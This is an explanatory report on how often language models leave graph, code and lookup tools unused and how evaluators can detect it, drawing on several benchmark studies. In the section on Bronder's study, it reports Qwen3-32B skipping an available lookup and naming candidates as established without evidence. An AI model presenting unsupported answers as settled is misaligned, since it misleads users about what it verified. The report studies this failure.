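# Do language models answer graph and algorithm questions without using the tools they are given, and how can evaluators tell?

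## What it means to answer a graph question without the tool

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a prompt, using billions of numerical weights that its developers set by training it on large amounts of text. Developers often connect the model to tools, which are ordinary software it can call, such as a search engine, a calculator or a library of graph algorithms. Graph questions seem well suited to tools because a graph algorithm is exact and gives the same output every time, while a model that writes out the same steps in prose can make a mistake at any of them.

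A model can answer a question without using the tool it was given. For example, a model given a matching algorithm may answer a matching question with only a number, and that number may be right. Someone who sees only the number cannot tell whether the model ran the algorithm, worked the problem out in writing, or guessed.

### Two graphs on six vertices

A graph consists of vertices (also called nodes) and edges, each of which joins two vertices. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there. Suppose graphs A and B each have six vertices, numbered 1 to 6. Graph A has the edges 1-2, 2-3, 3-4, 4-5, 5-6 and 6-1, which form a single ring. Graph B has the same edges, except that 3-1 and 6-4 replace 3-4 and 6-1. It therefore consists of two separate triangles, one on vertices 1, 2 and 3 and the other on 4, 5 and 6.

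Two vertices are connected if a sequence of edges leads from one to the other. *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition in its benchmark of graph questions. A graph is connected if every pair of its vertices is connected. Graph A is connected because a path around the ring joins any two vertices, but Graph B is not, because no edge joins its triangles.

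A matching is a set of edges in which no two share a vertex, and a maximum matching is the largest such set. In A, the edges 1-2, 3-4 and 5-6 cover all six vertices, so the maximum is 3. In B, any two edges of a triangle share a vertex, so each triangle can contribute only one edge and the maximum is 2.

Colouring a graph means giving every vertex a colour so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, and the usual question is how few colours are needed. Graph A needs 2, one for the odd-numbered vertices and one for the even-numbered vertices. Graph B needs 3, because each vertex of a triangle is joined to the other two. The second triangle can reuse the colours of the first.

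So the two graphs give different answers to all three questions, but simple counts don't distinguish them. Both have six vertices and six edges, every vertex has degree 2, and each vertex number appears exactly twice in a written list of the edges.

Some answers come with a witness, a concrete object that proves them. The edges 1-2, 3-4 and 5-6 are a witness that A has a matching of size 3, and anyone can check them in seconds. Negative answers need a different sort of proof. B has no matching of size 3 because each of its triangles has an odd number of vertices, so pairing them off always leaves one over. Asking for a witness makes a lucky guess much harder, but it doesn't show how the model found the witness.

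### How a tool call works

When a model uses a tool, it "emits a structured request" and other software runs the tool, according to *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. That software, called the harness, also runs the model, offers it tools and records what happens.

Before the model writes anything, the harness gives it a description of each tool. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification of a common standard for connecting models to software, a description includes a name, an account of what the tool does in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments that the tool accepts. The schema of a matching tool might demand a single argument, "edges", in the form of a list of pairs of whole numbers. A model that has to find a maximum matching in graph B could then write this call:

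```json
{"name": "maximum_matching",
 "arguments": {"edges": [[1,2],[2,3],[3,1],[4,5],[5,6],[6,4]]}}
```

The harness parses the request, and it or the tool's own server checks the arguments against the schema. The algorithm then runs on the six edges and sends back a result, perhaps this one:

```json
{"size": 2, "matching": [[1,2],[4,5]]}
```

The harness adds the result of a tool call to the model's context, and the model continues writing from there. It may make several more calls before it answers. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) represents a call as a pair *c* = ⟨*n*, *args*⟩, where *n* is the tool's name and *args* are its arguments, which must conform to that tool's parameter specification *p*.

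After a tool returns a result, the model still has to write the final answer, and it can copy the result, misread it or write something unrelated. A result is unused if the final answer does not depend on it. The transcript (the full record of prompts, model text, calls, errors, results and final answer) shows whether a tool returned a result, but it does not directly show whether the final answer depended on that result.

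The model must still turn the question into a tool call. *GraphTool-Instruction* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) divides this work into extracting the graph from the prompt, naming the right tool and filling in its parameters. A shortest-path tool, for instance, needs a start and an end as well as the graph. The extraction step is easy to underrate. Suppose the model copies graph B into its call with [3,4] in place of [3,1]. The call is valid and the algorithm runs correctly, but it returns 3 because the miscopied graph contains the matching 1-2, 3-4, 5-6. The right answer for B was 2.

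The model can answer at any point without calling a tool. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model decides whether to call one. A skipped tool is one that was available but that the model never tried to call. In a rejected call, the model did try, but the call failed parsing or the schema check, so the tool never ran.

### Where a correct answer can come from

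In the simplest case, the tool ran on the right graph and the model reported its output. However, *MCPToolBench++* (Fan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) points out that a server can return a success code with an error message, so some calls logged as successful may have returned no result.

A model can also recall the answer. The Petersen graph, a common example in graph theory courses, has 10 vertices and 15 edges and needs 3 colours. If a question names the graph, the model can answer without seeing its edges, because it may have learned the number 3 in the same way as the capital of France. Recall is also possible without a name if the model saw the same edge list with its answer during training. A model could recall answers about graphs A and B too, since teachers and textbooks often use that pair to show that degrees do not determine a graph.

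The third possibility is working in text, where the model carries out an algorithm in its written reasoning. To check whether graph B is connected, it might start at 1, mark it, and then mark its neighbours, 2 and 3. The neighbours of 2 are 1 and 3, and those of 3 are 1 and 2, all of which are already marked. The search ends with 4, 5 and 6 unmarked, so the graph is disconnected. This is breadth-first search, which a connectivity tool might also run, but here nothing outside the model checks the steps.

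A model that guesses from surface features can give much the same final answer as one that works through the graph. Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that one such feature is how often the prompt mentions a node, since a node that appears in many edges is probably connected to most others. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares a similar shortcut with a real algorithm.

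The algorithm uses a matrix *M* with a 1 in row *i*, column *j* if vertices *i* and *j* share an edge or are the same vertex, and a 0 otherwise. The same entry in *M*^*k* counts the walks of *k* steps from *i* to *j*, where a step may stay at the same vertex. In a graph with *n* vertices, *i* and *j* are connected exactly when their entry in *M*^*n* is above zero. For example, the entry for vertices 1 and 4 is 0 in every power of *M* for graph B, but for graph A it is already 2 in *M*³, which counts the walks 1-2-3-4 and 1-6-5-4.

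The shortcut uses only degrees, predicting that two vertices are connected when both have high degree. Every vertex in both graphs has degree 2, so the shortcut must give the same answer for vertices 1 and 4 in each graph, and one of those answers is wrong. Any rule for connectivity, matching or colouring that relies only on counts of vertices, edges and degrees fails in the same way. Such a rule may still do rather well on a typical random graph, which makes it hard to spot.

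Some harnesses also let a model write and run a program, so the model may skip the supplied matching tool and write its own matching code. *GraphSkill* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) separates text-based methods, which reason over a written-out graph, from code-based methods, which use an executed program to do the reasoning. If a tool-free answer means a final answer given in an episode in which no tool call was successfully executed, then an answer from executed code is not tool-free, because the code runner is a tool. But the model still skipped the graph tool, and a yes-or-no tally of tool use will hide that. A model that writes code and then predicts its output without running it is working in text.

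The last kind is the fallback answer, which a model gives after all its attempted tool calls have been rejected or have failed. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a different ending, in which Claude retries an invalid request two or three times and then apologises to the user. A model that answers anyway may recall the answer, work it out in text or guess, so the term "fallback" only describes what happened before the answer.

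A model can mix these ways of answering in one episode. It might guess and then call the tool to confirm, or recall that the Petersen graph needs 3 colours and then write out a colouring to match.

### Recalled facts and recalled procedures

A model's trained weights hold both facts and procedures. Parametric knowledge means anything held in those weights, rather than read in the prompt or obtained from a tool. People often say that a model which skipped its tool answered from parametric knowledge, which is accurate but not very helpful because the term doesn't distinguish facts from procedures.

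Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use two simple questions to distinguish retrieving an answer from working it out. The first asks for the tallest mountain in the world and its height. The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to retrieve it. The second asks for (7 − 4) × 7. The prompt supplies every number, so the model only needs to know how to subtract and multiply, and it may never have seen that particular calculation before.

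A model can answer the Petersen question by recalling a fact, as it would for the mountain. Working out the connectivity of graph B in text is more like doing the sum, because the edges come from the prompt and only the search procedure comes from the weights. Calling both "answering from memory" suggests that the model had seen graph B before, which a correct answer by search doesn't require.

Definitions written for factual questions can add to the confusion when applied to graphs. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) defines factual knowledge as the ability to answer short questions correctly without external tools. That definition is sensible for questions about mountains. But under it, a model that correctly answered "Is graph B connected?" by searching the graph without a tool would count as knowing a fact.

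There is a further difficulty, which is that calling a tool draws on the weights as well. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) divides a model's *N* parameters by function:

*N* = *N*_fact + *N*_proc + *N*_ling

The terms stand for stored facts, procedural skills (including both reasoning and tool use) and command of language. Real networks may not divide this neatly, but if the division is even roughly right, parametric knowledge plays a part in every episode, including those in which the tool supplied the answer. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the weights contributed the answer itself, a method for finding it, or only the ability to write a valid call.

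The distinction between recalling a fact and recalling a procedure is not always clear. A model might notice that graph A is a ring of even length and recall that such rings need 2 colours. The colour count is then a stored fact, but the model had to read the prompt to see that it applied. Written reasoning can be ambiguous too. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) treats reasoning as something that can help a model bring out facts it already holds, so a long passage of text before an answer could be either computation or a roundabout way of recalling a fact.

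### Why an evaluator should care

How a model gets its answers matters a good deal to most evaluators, because they want to draw conclusions that go beyond a fixed set of questions. It hardly matters if the only goal is to get those questions right.

Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no connectivity questions, half of which have the answer "yes". The first calls the tool on 60 questions and gets them all right, then guesses on the other 40 and gets about 20 right by luck, for a score of about 80. The second calls the tool every time but miscopies the graph on 20 questions and gets those wrong, so it also scores 80. An evaluator can't tell from these scores that the first model calls the tool too rarely while the second miscopies graphs. Better instructions about when to call the tool might help the first model, but they would not help the second, because it already calls the tool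 on every question.

In *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) excluded code execution from their main protocol because they wanted to measure reasoning. They argued that a model that hands over the hardest parts, remembering the graph and carrying out the steps, no longer shows its own ability to do them. An evaluator testing tool use has the opposite problem, because answers produced without the tool distort the score.

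The route also affects how well a score predicts performance on new questions. A recalled answer doesn't help once someone changes a few edges. Working in text takes more steps as the graph grows, and each step can introduce an error. A guess from degrees may work on random graphs of any size and still fail on a pair as small as A and B. Executing an algorithm avoids these problems, provided the model can still enter a large graph into the call without a mistake.

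## How often models leave graph tools unused

A skip rate is the share of episodes in which the model did not use the tool it was given. Evaluators can find it with little more than a search through the transcripts, but few studies of graph tools publish one. The closest thing to a direct count comes from software engineering, where the graph shows which program files depend on which others.

### A dependency graph that went unused in 51 of 88 trials

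Paipuru (2026), in *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, tested a tool called CodeCompass with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent had to edit a blogging application of about 3,500 lines of Python. Paipuru represented the application as a graph of 71 files and 255 edges. An edge joins two files if one imports the other, or if one defines a class that the other extends or creates objects from. Given a file's name, the tool only looks up its neighbours in this graph and does not run a graph algorithm.

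Each of 30 tasks described a change to the code, and Paipuru listed the files the agent needed to read or edit for each task. The tasks come in three groups of ten. In the semantic group, a keyword search on the task description finds all the required files. In the structural group, the description names one or two files and the rest are a few import steps away. In the hidden group, the remaining files share no vocabulary with the description. For example, one hidden task asks for a logger parameter in the BaseRepository class. A complete change also involves database.py, but nothing in the description suggests that file.

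Paipuru gave Claude Code the CodeCompass graph tool and instructed it in the prompt to call the tool before editing anything, but it never did in 51 of the 88 completed trials with CodeCompass (58%). The experiment also tested Claude Code alone and with a list of files from a keyword search. Paipuru planned three runs of every task in each of the three setups, but a few trials failed when the API credit ran out.

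The table gives the split by group. Coverage is the share of the required files that the agent opened or edited, whether or not the resulting code worked.

| Task group | Trials with a call | Mean coverage with CodeCompass available | Mean coverage with Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 6 of 27 | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Structural | 0 of 30 | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| Hidden | 31 of 31 | 99.4% | 76.2% |

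The agent called the tool in every hidden trial but in no structural trial, even though Paipuru had designed the tool for structural dependencies. The agent may have consulted the graph in fewer than the 37 trials with a call, because Paipuru also counted calls to a keyword search on the same server.

### Why the contrast in coverage is not the effect of the tool

Mean coverage was 99.5% in the 37 trials with a tool call and 80.2% in the 51 without. This comparison is mostly between different tasks, since 31 of the 37 trials with a call were on hidden tasks and none of the 51 without a call were. The 19-point difference is therefore not a reliable measure of how much calling the tool helps.

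The prompt differed too. On the hidden tasks, the agent first called the tool in 30 of 35 trials. Paipuru then moved the instruction into a mandatory checklist at the end of the prompt, which raised the count to 31 of 31 and mean coverage from 96.6% to 99.4%. Paipuru describes no such revision for the other groups. The revision can explain only a little of the gap between the groups, since the count before it was already 30 of 35, compared with 0 of 30.

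This also seems to explain why the paper gives the skip rate as 58% in the results but 61% in the discussion. If the 35 original hidden trials replace the 31 later ones, the agent skipped the tool in 56 of 92 trials, or 61%. The higher figure is probably left over from the first prompt.

A fairer comparison is between the hidden tasks with CodeCompass (99.4%) and the same tasks without it (76.2%), because Paipuru, not the model, determined which trials had the tool. But the CodeCompass prompt also told the agent to read every file the tool returned, so the 23-point gain is the combined effect of the tool and the instructions.

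Calculations from the published averages put coverage at about 100% in the six semantic trials with a tool call and about 86% in the 21 without one. This comparison keeps the type of task roughly constant, but the six trials could come from as few as two tasks, and those may have been easy.

### Near-complete tool use when the graph sits in a database

Shi, Adunts and Panagiotas (2025) got a very different result in *GDS Agent for Advanced Graph Algorithmic Reasoning*, which they have since updated with models from 2026. They work at Neo4j, a graph database company, and their agent gives a model access to Neo4j's library of graph algorithms. They wrote questions about two databases, one of the London Underground map and the other of the houses and battles in *Game of Thrones*, and listed the tool calls they expected for each question.

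Recall measures tool use. For each question, it is the number of expected calls that the model made divided by the total number expected, and these values are averaged over all 88 questions. Answer match is the share of the expected answer items that the model got right.

| Model | Tool recall | Answer match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.923 | 0.295 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.985 | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.977 | 0.755 |
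| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.972 | 0.696 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.980 | 0.736 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.970 | 0.658 |

Recall measures the share of expected tool calls that a model makes, so a recall of 0.97 does not mean that the model skipped the algorithm on 3% of questions. One of the London questions asks whether a passenger can get from any station to any other. Shi and colleagues expect three calls: one to see what the database contains, one to load the stations and links into memory, and one to run a connected-components algorithm. A model that made the first two calls and then guessed "Yes" would be correct and have a recall of two thirds on that question.

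If every question expected three calls, a model with recall of 0.97 could have left out the algorithm on as many as 9% of questions. For GPT-4o, the maximum would be 23%. The true rates are probably lower, because some of the missing calls will have been preparatory. A model can also run an algorithm through a call that is not on the list of expected calls. In one example, the agent had to find the two stations furthest apart. The output of the shortest-path tool was too long, so the agent ran the same algorithm again through a general database query. An agent that went straight to the query would miss an expected call even though it had run the algorithm.

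Even the ceilings for the five newer models are far below Paipuru's 58%. But calling the right algorithm did not guarantee a right answer, as the last column of the table shows. Four of the six models gave the expected answer of 4 when asked for the "core value" of Stockwell station, a measure of how well connected its surroundings are. Opus 5.5 answered 2 and GPT-4o answered 8. The database stores each link in both directions, and the models had loaded the links in different ways, so the same algorithm ran on different graphs.

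Shi and colleagues also tested GPT-5 without their tools on a database of about 17 million cryptocurrency transfers. They asked it to trace the money from a large theft using the Neo4j algorithms. The model had to write its own Python and could have written its own analysis too, but it called the algorithm library in 27 of 30 runs.

### Do models call only when they cannot read the data?

One likely reason for the gap between the two studies is that Claude Code could get the information it needed without the graph tools. It could search the blogging application and open any file with its ordinary tools. The London graph exists only in the database, so a model that makes no calls has no edges except those it remembers from the Underground. Paipuru similarly argues that ordinary searching already gets the agent most of the required files on semantic and structural tasks, so another call may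 not seem worthwhile.

The hidden tasks do not fit this explanation well. The agent could open those files just as easily as the others, yet it called the graph tool in 30 of 35 trials under the original prompt. Paipuru suggests that the model calls the tool when it detects that a task is difficult, but also argues that it cannot detect in advance that a dependency is hidden. These claims seem to conflict. Something about the hidden tasks prompted the calls, but the published counts do not show what.

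The studies differ in other ways. The GDS agent has written instructions that describe the usual order of work, and some of the questions name the algorithm to run. Most of the models are also newer than Sonnet 4.5. A clean test, which none of the studies in this section ran, would give a model the same questions and instructions throughout, with the graph written out in the prompt for half of the trials and available only through the tool for the rest.

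### Answering in text with a code interpreter to hand

Studies of code interpreters, which run programs that the model writes, mostly use arithmetic questions and puzzles. The prompt contains all the data the model needs, much like a graph question that lists its edges.

In *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's models multiplication problems of increasing size. GPT-4o correctly answered the small ones in text and the very large ones with code. It made mistakes on the medium-sized ones, which it still answered in text even though the numbers were too long for it to multiply that way. The smaller GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 switched to code much earlier and got every problem right.

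Chen and colleagues also used Game 24, in which the player combines a few given numbers into an expression equal to 24. GPT-4o never used code and solved 18% of the puzzles, while GPT-4o-mini used code on most of them and solved 62%. The larger model apparently did worse because it skipped the interpreter. When the researchers added an instruction to use code, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 18% to 63% on Game 24 and from 84% to 100% on multiplication. But the same instruction lowered its success rate from 54% to 46% on a path-planning task and from 37% to 21% on BoxNet, a robot-planning task.

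These results are from 2024, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But in the Neo4j study, where its recall was 0.92, the same model called graph tools on most questions about a database it could not read. It never called the interpreter on the puzzles, which it could read. This difference fits the access explanation rather well.

Being able to read the data in the prompt may let a model skip the tool, but it doesn't mean the model will, as Sudoku shows. In *CodeSteer*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 37 symbolic tasks with 100 samples each. It solved none of the Sudokus when it had to answer in text and all of them with the interpreter, so it must have run code on practically every one, although the whole grid was in the prompt. Yet it ignored the same kind of tool on another sort of puzzle.

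A model can call the interpreter without using code to find the answer. In one Game 24 example from the 2024 paper, the numbers are 1, 4, 6 and 12. GPT-3.5 wrote a program that searched through the possible orders and operations. GPT-4o-mini wrote an expression in text, (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, and used the interpreter to evaluate it. The result was 25, so it tried another expression. A log would show successful calls for both models, even though only GPT-3.5 used code for the search. The graph equivalent would be a model that guesses a colouring and runs a line of code to check it.

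To catch this, *CodeSteer* uses a script that looks for loops, searches and permutations in the model's code and scores its complexity. It also trains a small model to tell GPT-4o when to use code and when to try again. On a scale where 100 means matching the best method on every task, GPT-4o scored 53.3 without extra help, 70.5 with OpenAI's interpreter and 86.4 with the small model's guidance. The gain from 70.5 to 86.4 suggests that GPT-4o could have made better use of code, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-4o skipped code, because the guidance also added checks and repeated attempts.

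*R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar hint. It reports tests of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 37 reasoning and planning tasks. The model's average accuracy was 44.1% when it reasoned in text alone and 44.4% when it was given a code interpreter, so offering the tool made almost no difference. After the model was trained to mix text and code, it scored 72.4%. The untrained model may have called the interpreter too rarely or written poor programs, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish between the two. The paper also includes an example of GPT-5 failing to use the interpreter, but one example does not show how often this happens with newer models.

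### Skipping a call when nothing else can settle the question

Access alone may not determine whether a model calls a tool, even when the tool holds the only copy of the missing information. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) tested a close version of this case, with small tables in place of graphs. Each table lists five candidates, and the model has to say whether exactly one of them meets the conditions. The answer depends on an entry that reads "NOT_SUPPLIED", which the prompt defines as unknown, not false. The prompt also forbids unstated assumptions, gives the location of the missing entry and allows one call to look it up.

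Bronder collected 512 first responses from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, using 256 prompts with two random seeds each. The model called the tool in 469 responses, answered without calling it in 39, and reached the output length limit in the other four. Of the 39 answers given without a call, 33 named a candidate as established although the table did not support that. In one of these cases, the model's reasoning included a statement that the missing entry could change the result, but the model then treated the entry as a "no" and answered.

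Qwen3-32B skipped the tool call about 8% of the time when it had no other way to get the information. Google's Gemma 4 made the call in all 512 of its responses. These rates suggest that models usually, but not always, call a tool when they can't get the information without it.

The skips were also inconsistent. The 33 unsupported claims came from 31 prompts, and 29 of those prompts produced an unsupported claim with only one of the two seeds. An evaluator who ran each question once would have missed many of them. In an earlier experiment with the same Qwen set-up, Bronder found 21 unsupported claims in 64 responses, and in a later one 4 in 64, so a skip rate from one batch of prompts may not hold for the next.

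In the experiment with 21 unsupported claims, 11 were right by luck. The model gave 54 correct answers out of 64, but it had the evidence for only 43.

Bronder then tested whether the model could have used the missing entry if it had queried the tool. He restarted each of the 33 cases from the unsupported claim and supplied a tool reply. When the reply ruled out the model's answer, the model withdrew it in all 33 cases. When the reply had the same format but contained no information, the model never changed its answer, so the extra turn alone did not cause the withdrawals. The model could use the entry once it had it, but it had failed to query the tool.

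This kind of skipped tool call is more clear-cut than most on graph questions, because reasoning in text cannot recover an entry that is missing from the table.

### A graph server without a skip rate

*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) initially seems a better source because its benchmark includes a server of graph algorithms. That server's tools include tests for whether a graph is connected and whether a path exists between two vertices. The other 14 servers cover things like messaging, shopping, flights and share trading, and the benchmark has more than 300 tools in total.

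The benchmark does not report how often models skip the graph tools. In each of its 47 tasks, a model has to get something done in the simulated applications, such as buying ten kilograms of grapes. The benchmark then compares the final state of the applications with the state the task required. Running a graph algorithm does not change that state, so skipping a graph call would affect the score only if it led to a wrong action elsewhere.

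Li and colleagues do count calls, separating valid ones from those that failed when the tool ran and those that were malformed. GPT-5.1 averaged 2.55 valid calls per task and succeeded on 19% of the tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged 10.23 and succeeded on 55%. GPT-5.1 often gave up after an error, so its low count alone is not evidence that it skipped tools. In one case it only had to "like" a post, but it stopped after receiving a network error message with an instruction to try again.

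The paper describes one kind of skipped call, in which models often failed to check the state of an application before acting on it. One agent added items to a shopping basket and paid without checking what was already there, so it also bought a banana that nobody had requested. Li and colleagues call this the most pervasive failure in their benchmark, but they do not report what share of possible checks the models skipped.

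### Connectivity, matching and colouring

Very little of this evidence concerns the three problems that graphs A and B illustrate. Connectivity has the most evidence of the three, since the Neo4j tools include two for connected components and at least one of the London questions is about connectivity. But the recall figures are averages over all the questions, so there is no separate rate for connectivity. The London question is also a weak test of whether the answer came from the tool, because anyone who has heard of the London Underground would guess that its stations are connected.

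The Neo4j agent also has a colouring tool, and *ComplexMCP* has one that tests whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that two colours are enough. Neither study gives a skip rate for these tools. The closest result on colouring may be the one for Sudoku, which is a type of graph colouring problem. The 81 cells are the vertices, the nine digits are the colours, and an edge joins any two cells in the same row, column or box. GPT-4o evidently ran code on nearly all of those puzzles, but it had to write the program itself because it wasn't given a colouring tool.

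Neither the Neo4j agent nor the graph server in *ComplexMCP* has a dedicated matching tool. The Neo4j agent does have a maximum-flow tool, which can find a maximum matching in a bipartite graph, but only if the model restates the problem as a flow problem. Shi and colleagues mention GABench, a 2026 benchmark that scores agents on their choice of graph tools as well as on their answers.

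## Why a model calls or skips a tool, and when skipping is a fault

A skip rate doesn't show how many of the skips mattered. Graph B is small enough that a capable model can check its connectivity in a few lines of text, so a tool call would add little. The same model may lose track of the edges in a graph with 500, and a weaker model may make mistakes even on graph B. Researchers have therefore begun to measure the need for a tool separately for each model and question. The experiments in this section use arithmetic, factual questions, short programs and similar tasks, and none tests connectivity, matching or colouring.

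### Tool necessity depends on the model as well as the question

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question ten times without tools. They labelled the tool unnecessary for that model on that question if all ten answers were right, and necessary otherwise.

They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it. The 4,000 arithmetic problems came with a calculator and ranged from 21 + 59 to chains of more than 30 terms. The 817 factual questions, from the TruthfulQA test set, came with a search tool. A mismatch is a necessary call that the model skipped or an unnecessary call that it made. The call rates in the table are calculated from the published counts.

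| Model | Task | Call rate when necessary | Call rate when unnecessary | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Arithmetic | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Arithmetic | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Factual | 32% | 18% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Factual | 40% | 34% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 43% | 21% | 30.8% |
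| Llama-3.2-3B | Factual | 26% | 17% | 32.8% |

Three of the four models skipped the calculator on at least 70% of the problems where they needed it. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator more often when it didn't need it than when it did. Qwen3-8B made 1,526 unnecessary calls on arithmetic and skipped 140 necessary ones, but on the factual questions it skipped more necessary calls than it made unnecessary ones.

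The mismatch rate is a crude measure because it counts a wasted call and a missed one equally. Qwen3-4B needed the calculator on only 21% of the arithmetic problems, so it could have cut its mismatch rate from 26.5% to 21% by never calling it. On the factual questions, all four models would have had a lower mismatch rate if they had never searched. For an evaluator who cares about missed calls, the call rate on questions that need the tool is a better measure.

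A tool call is labelled "necessary" if the model fails even once in ten tries without the tool. A model that is right 95% of the time still has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.95^10), so some of the "necessary" calls that models skipped were for questions they usually answer correctly. When Cheng and colleagues raised the number of tries from 5 to 15, the average share of arithmetic problems labelled necessary rose from 26.2% to 34.7%.

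The label can also overstate what a model can do without the tool, especially on yes-or-no graph questions. A model that calls every graph connected would be right about graph A ten times out of ten without examining an edge, and the tool would look unnecessary. Asking about graph B as well would reveal that the model gives the same answer for both graphs.

Other researchers decide in advance which tasks need a tool. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, classified tools by what they provide, such as live data or complex computation, and applied the same labels to every model. Their scores imply that GPT-5.5 judged tools unnecessary on 68% of the tasks labelled as needing none, but avoided calling them on only 33%. Some of those calls may have been useful checks, since GPT-5.5 did not pass all of these tasks, and a fixed label can't distinguish such checks from unnecessary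 calls.

### Overuse by default, and prompts that cut the wrong calls

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark focused on the decision to call a tool. It has 18 environments, each with its own simulated tools. Fifteen contain single problems, and the other three contain chains of three problems in which each answer is used in the next problem.

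The environments cover three reasons a model might need a tool. The first is that the numbers may be too large, even though the model knows the operation. It can add 20 and 20 without a tool, but may need one to multiply two 11-digit numbers. The second is that the model may not know a fact. It probably knows the capital of France, but it can't know anything about an organisation that the researchers invented. The third is that the model may make a mistake in a task with many steps, such as predicting the output of a program with 20 iterations. Graph questions that list their edges fit the third kind best, because the model has all the information and only has to carry out the search correctly. Questions about a graph that exists only in a database, like the London one, are closer to the second kind.

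Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. Without tools, the six Qwen and Llama models in the study averaged 69.4% on easy tasks, 54.4% on medium and 15.5% on hard.

When the prompt offered tools without saying how often to use them, each model made between about 2,100 and 4,400 calls on the 2,250 single-problem tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks, almost two per task. Sun and colleagues conclude that models overuse tools by default. That seems broadly right, although the models failed about 30% of the easy tasks without tools, so some of those calls were necessary. The totals don't rule out skipping. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.94 calls per task, which could mean one call on nearly every task, or two calls on nearly half of them and none on the rest.

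Sun and colleagues compared five prompts: one made tool use mandatory, one gave no guidance, one allowed tools "only if necessary", one described tools as expensive and asked the model to use them sparingly, and one prohibited them. "Only if necessary" had little effect, reducing calls by an average of 0.06 per task. The request to use tools sparingly cut Qwen3-4B's calls from 2,118 to 484, but its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 70.7%.

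The cuts also removed necessary calls. On easy tasks, Qwen3-4B made 0.84 fewer calls per task and lost 14.5 percentage points of accuracy. On hard tasks, it made only 0.48 fewer calls but lost 20.3 points, about two and a half times as much accuracy per call removed. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern for Qwen3-14B but not for Llama-3.3-70B, which made 0.34 fewer calls per hard task and lost only 0.2 points, apparently because it had been making calls it didn't need.

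An evaluator could easily cause a model to skip its graph tools. A sentence in the system prompt about saving money may be enough to make the model work through a large graph in text instead of calling a tool.

### Signs of necessity inside the model

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict something from them. For a hidden state *h*, it computes

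*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labelled examples. Sun and colleagues labelled 900 tasks by whether the model failed them without tools. They fitted a probe to the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and tested it on the other 2,250 tasks.

The probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across the six models. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needs the tool than to a randomly chosen task that doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

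This result doesn't quite establish Sun and colleagues' claim that models "already know" when they need a tool. Hard tasks tend to contain longer numbers and longer programs, and a probe could learn to recognise these without detecting any self-assessment by the model. A control probe trained only to separate easy tasks from hard ones did somewhat worse at similar call rates, but they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out surface cues. When they applied the original probe to questions from existing search benchmarks, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80. On graph questions, a probe might do well just by detecting the number of edges.

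Cheng and colleagues fitted one probe to predict whether a tool was needed and another to predict whether the model would call one. At the last layer and last word of the prompt, which drive the model's first output, the two probes pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. In the two models they traced question by question, most mismatches between need and action were cases where the necessity probe was right but the model did the opposite, which they call a knowing-doing gap.

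Only half of that account has causal evidence. Shifting the hidden states along the calling direction reversed between 66% and 100% of the wrong decisions, so that direction does influence whether the model calls. Cheng and colleagues had no equivalent test for the necessity direction, and they describe the necessity result as correlational. The hidden states contain information about whether the tool is needed, but the model may never have used it. The probe therefore doesn't establish that the model knew it needed the tool and skipped it anyway.

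A probe can be useful even if it doesn't explain why a model skipped a tool. When Cheng and colleagues used their probe to force or block calls, Qwen3-8B's mismatch on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. Sun and colleagues used theirs to choose the opening sentence of the model's reply, either "I need to use a tool for this question" or one saying the opposite. On average across the six models, this removed 38% of the calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell much more, from 79.5% to 69.7%.

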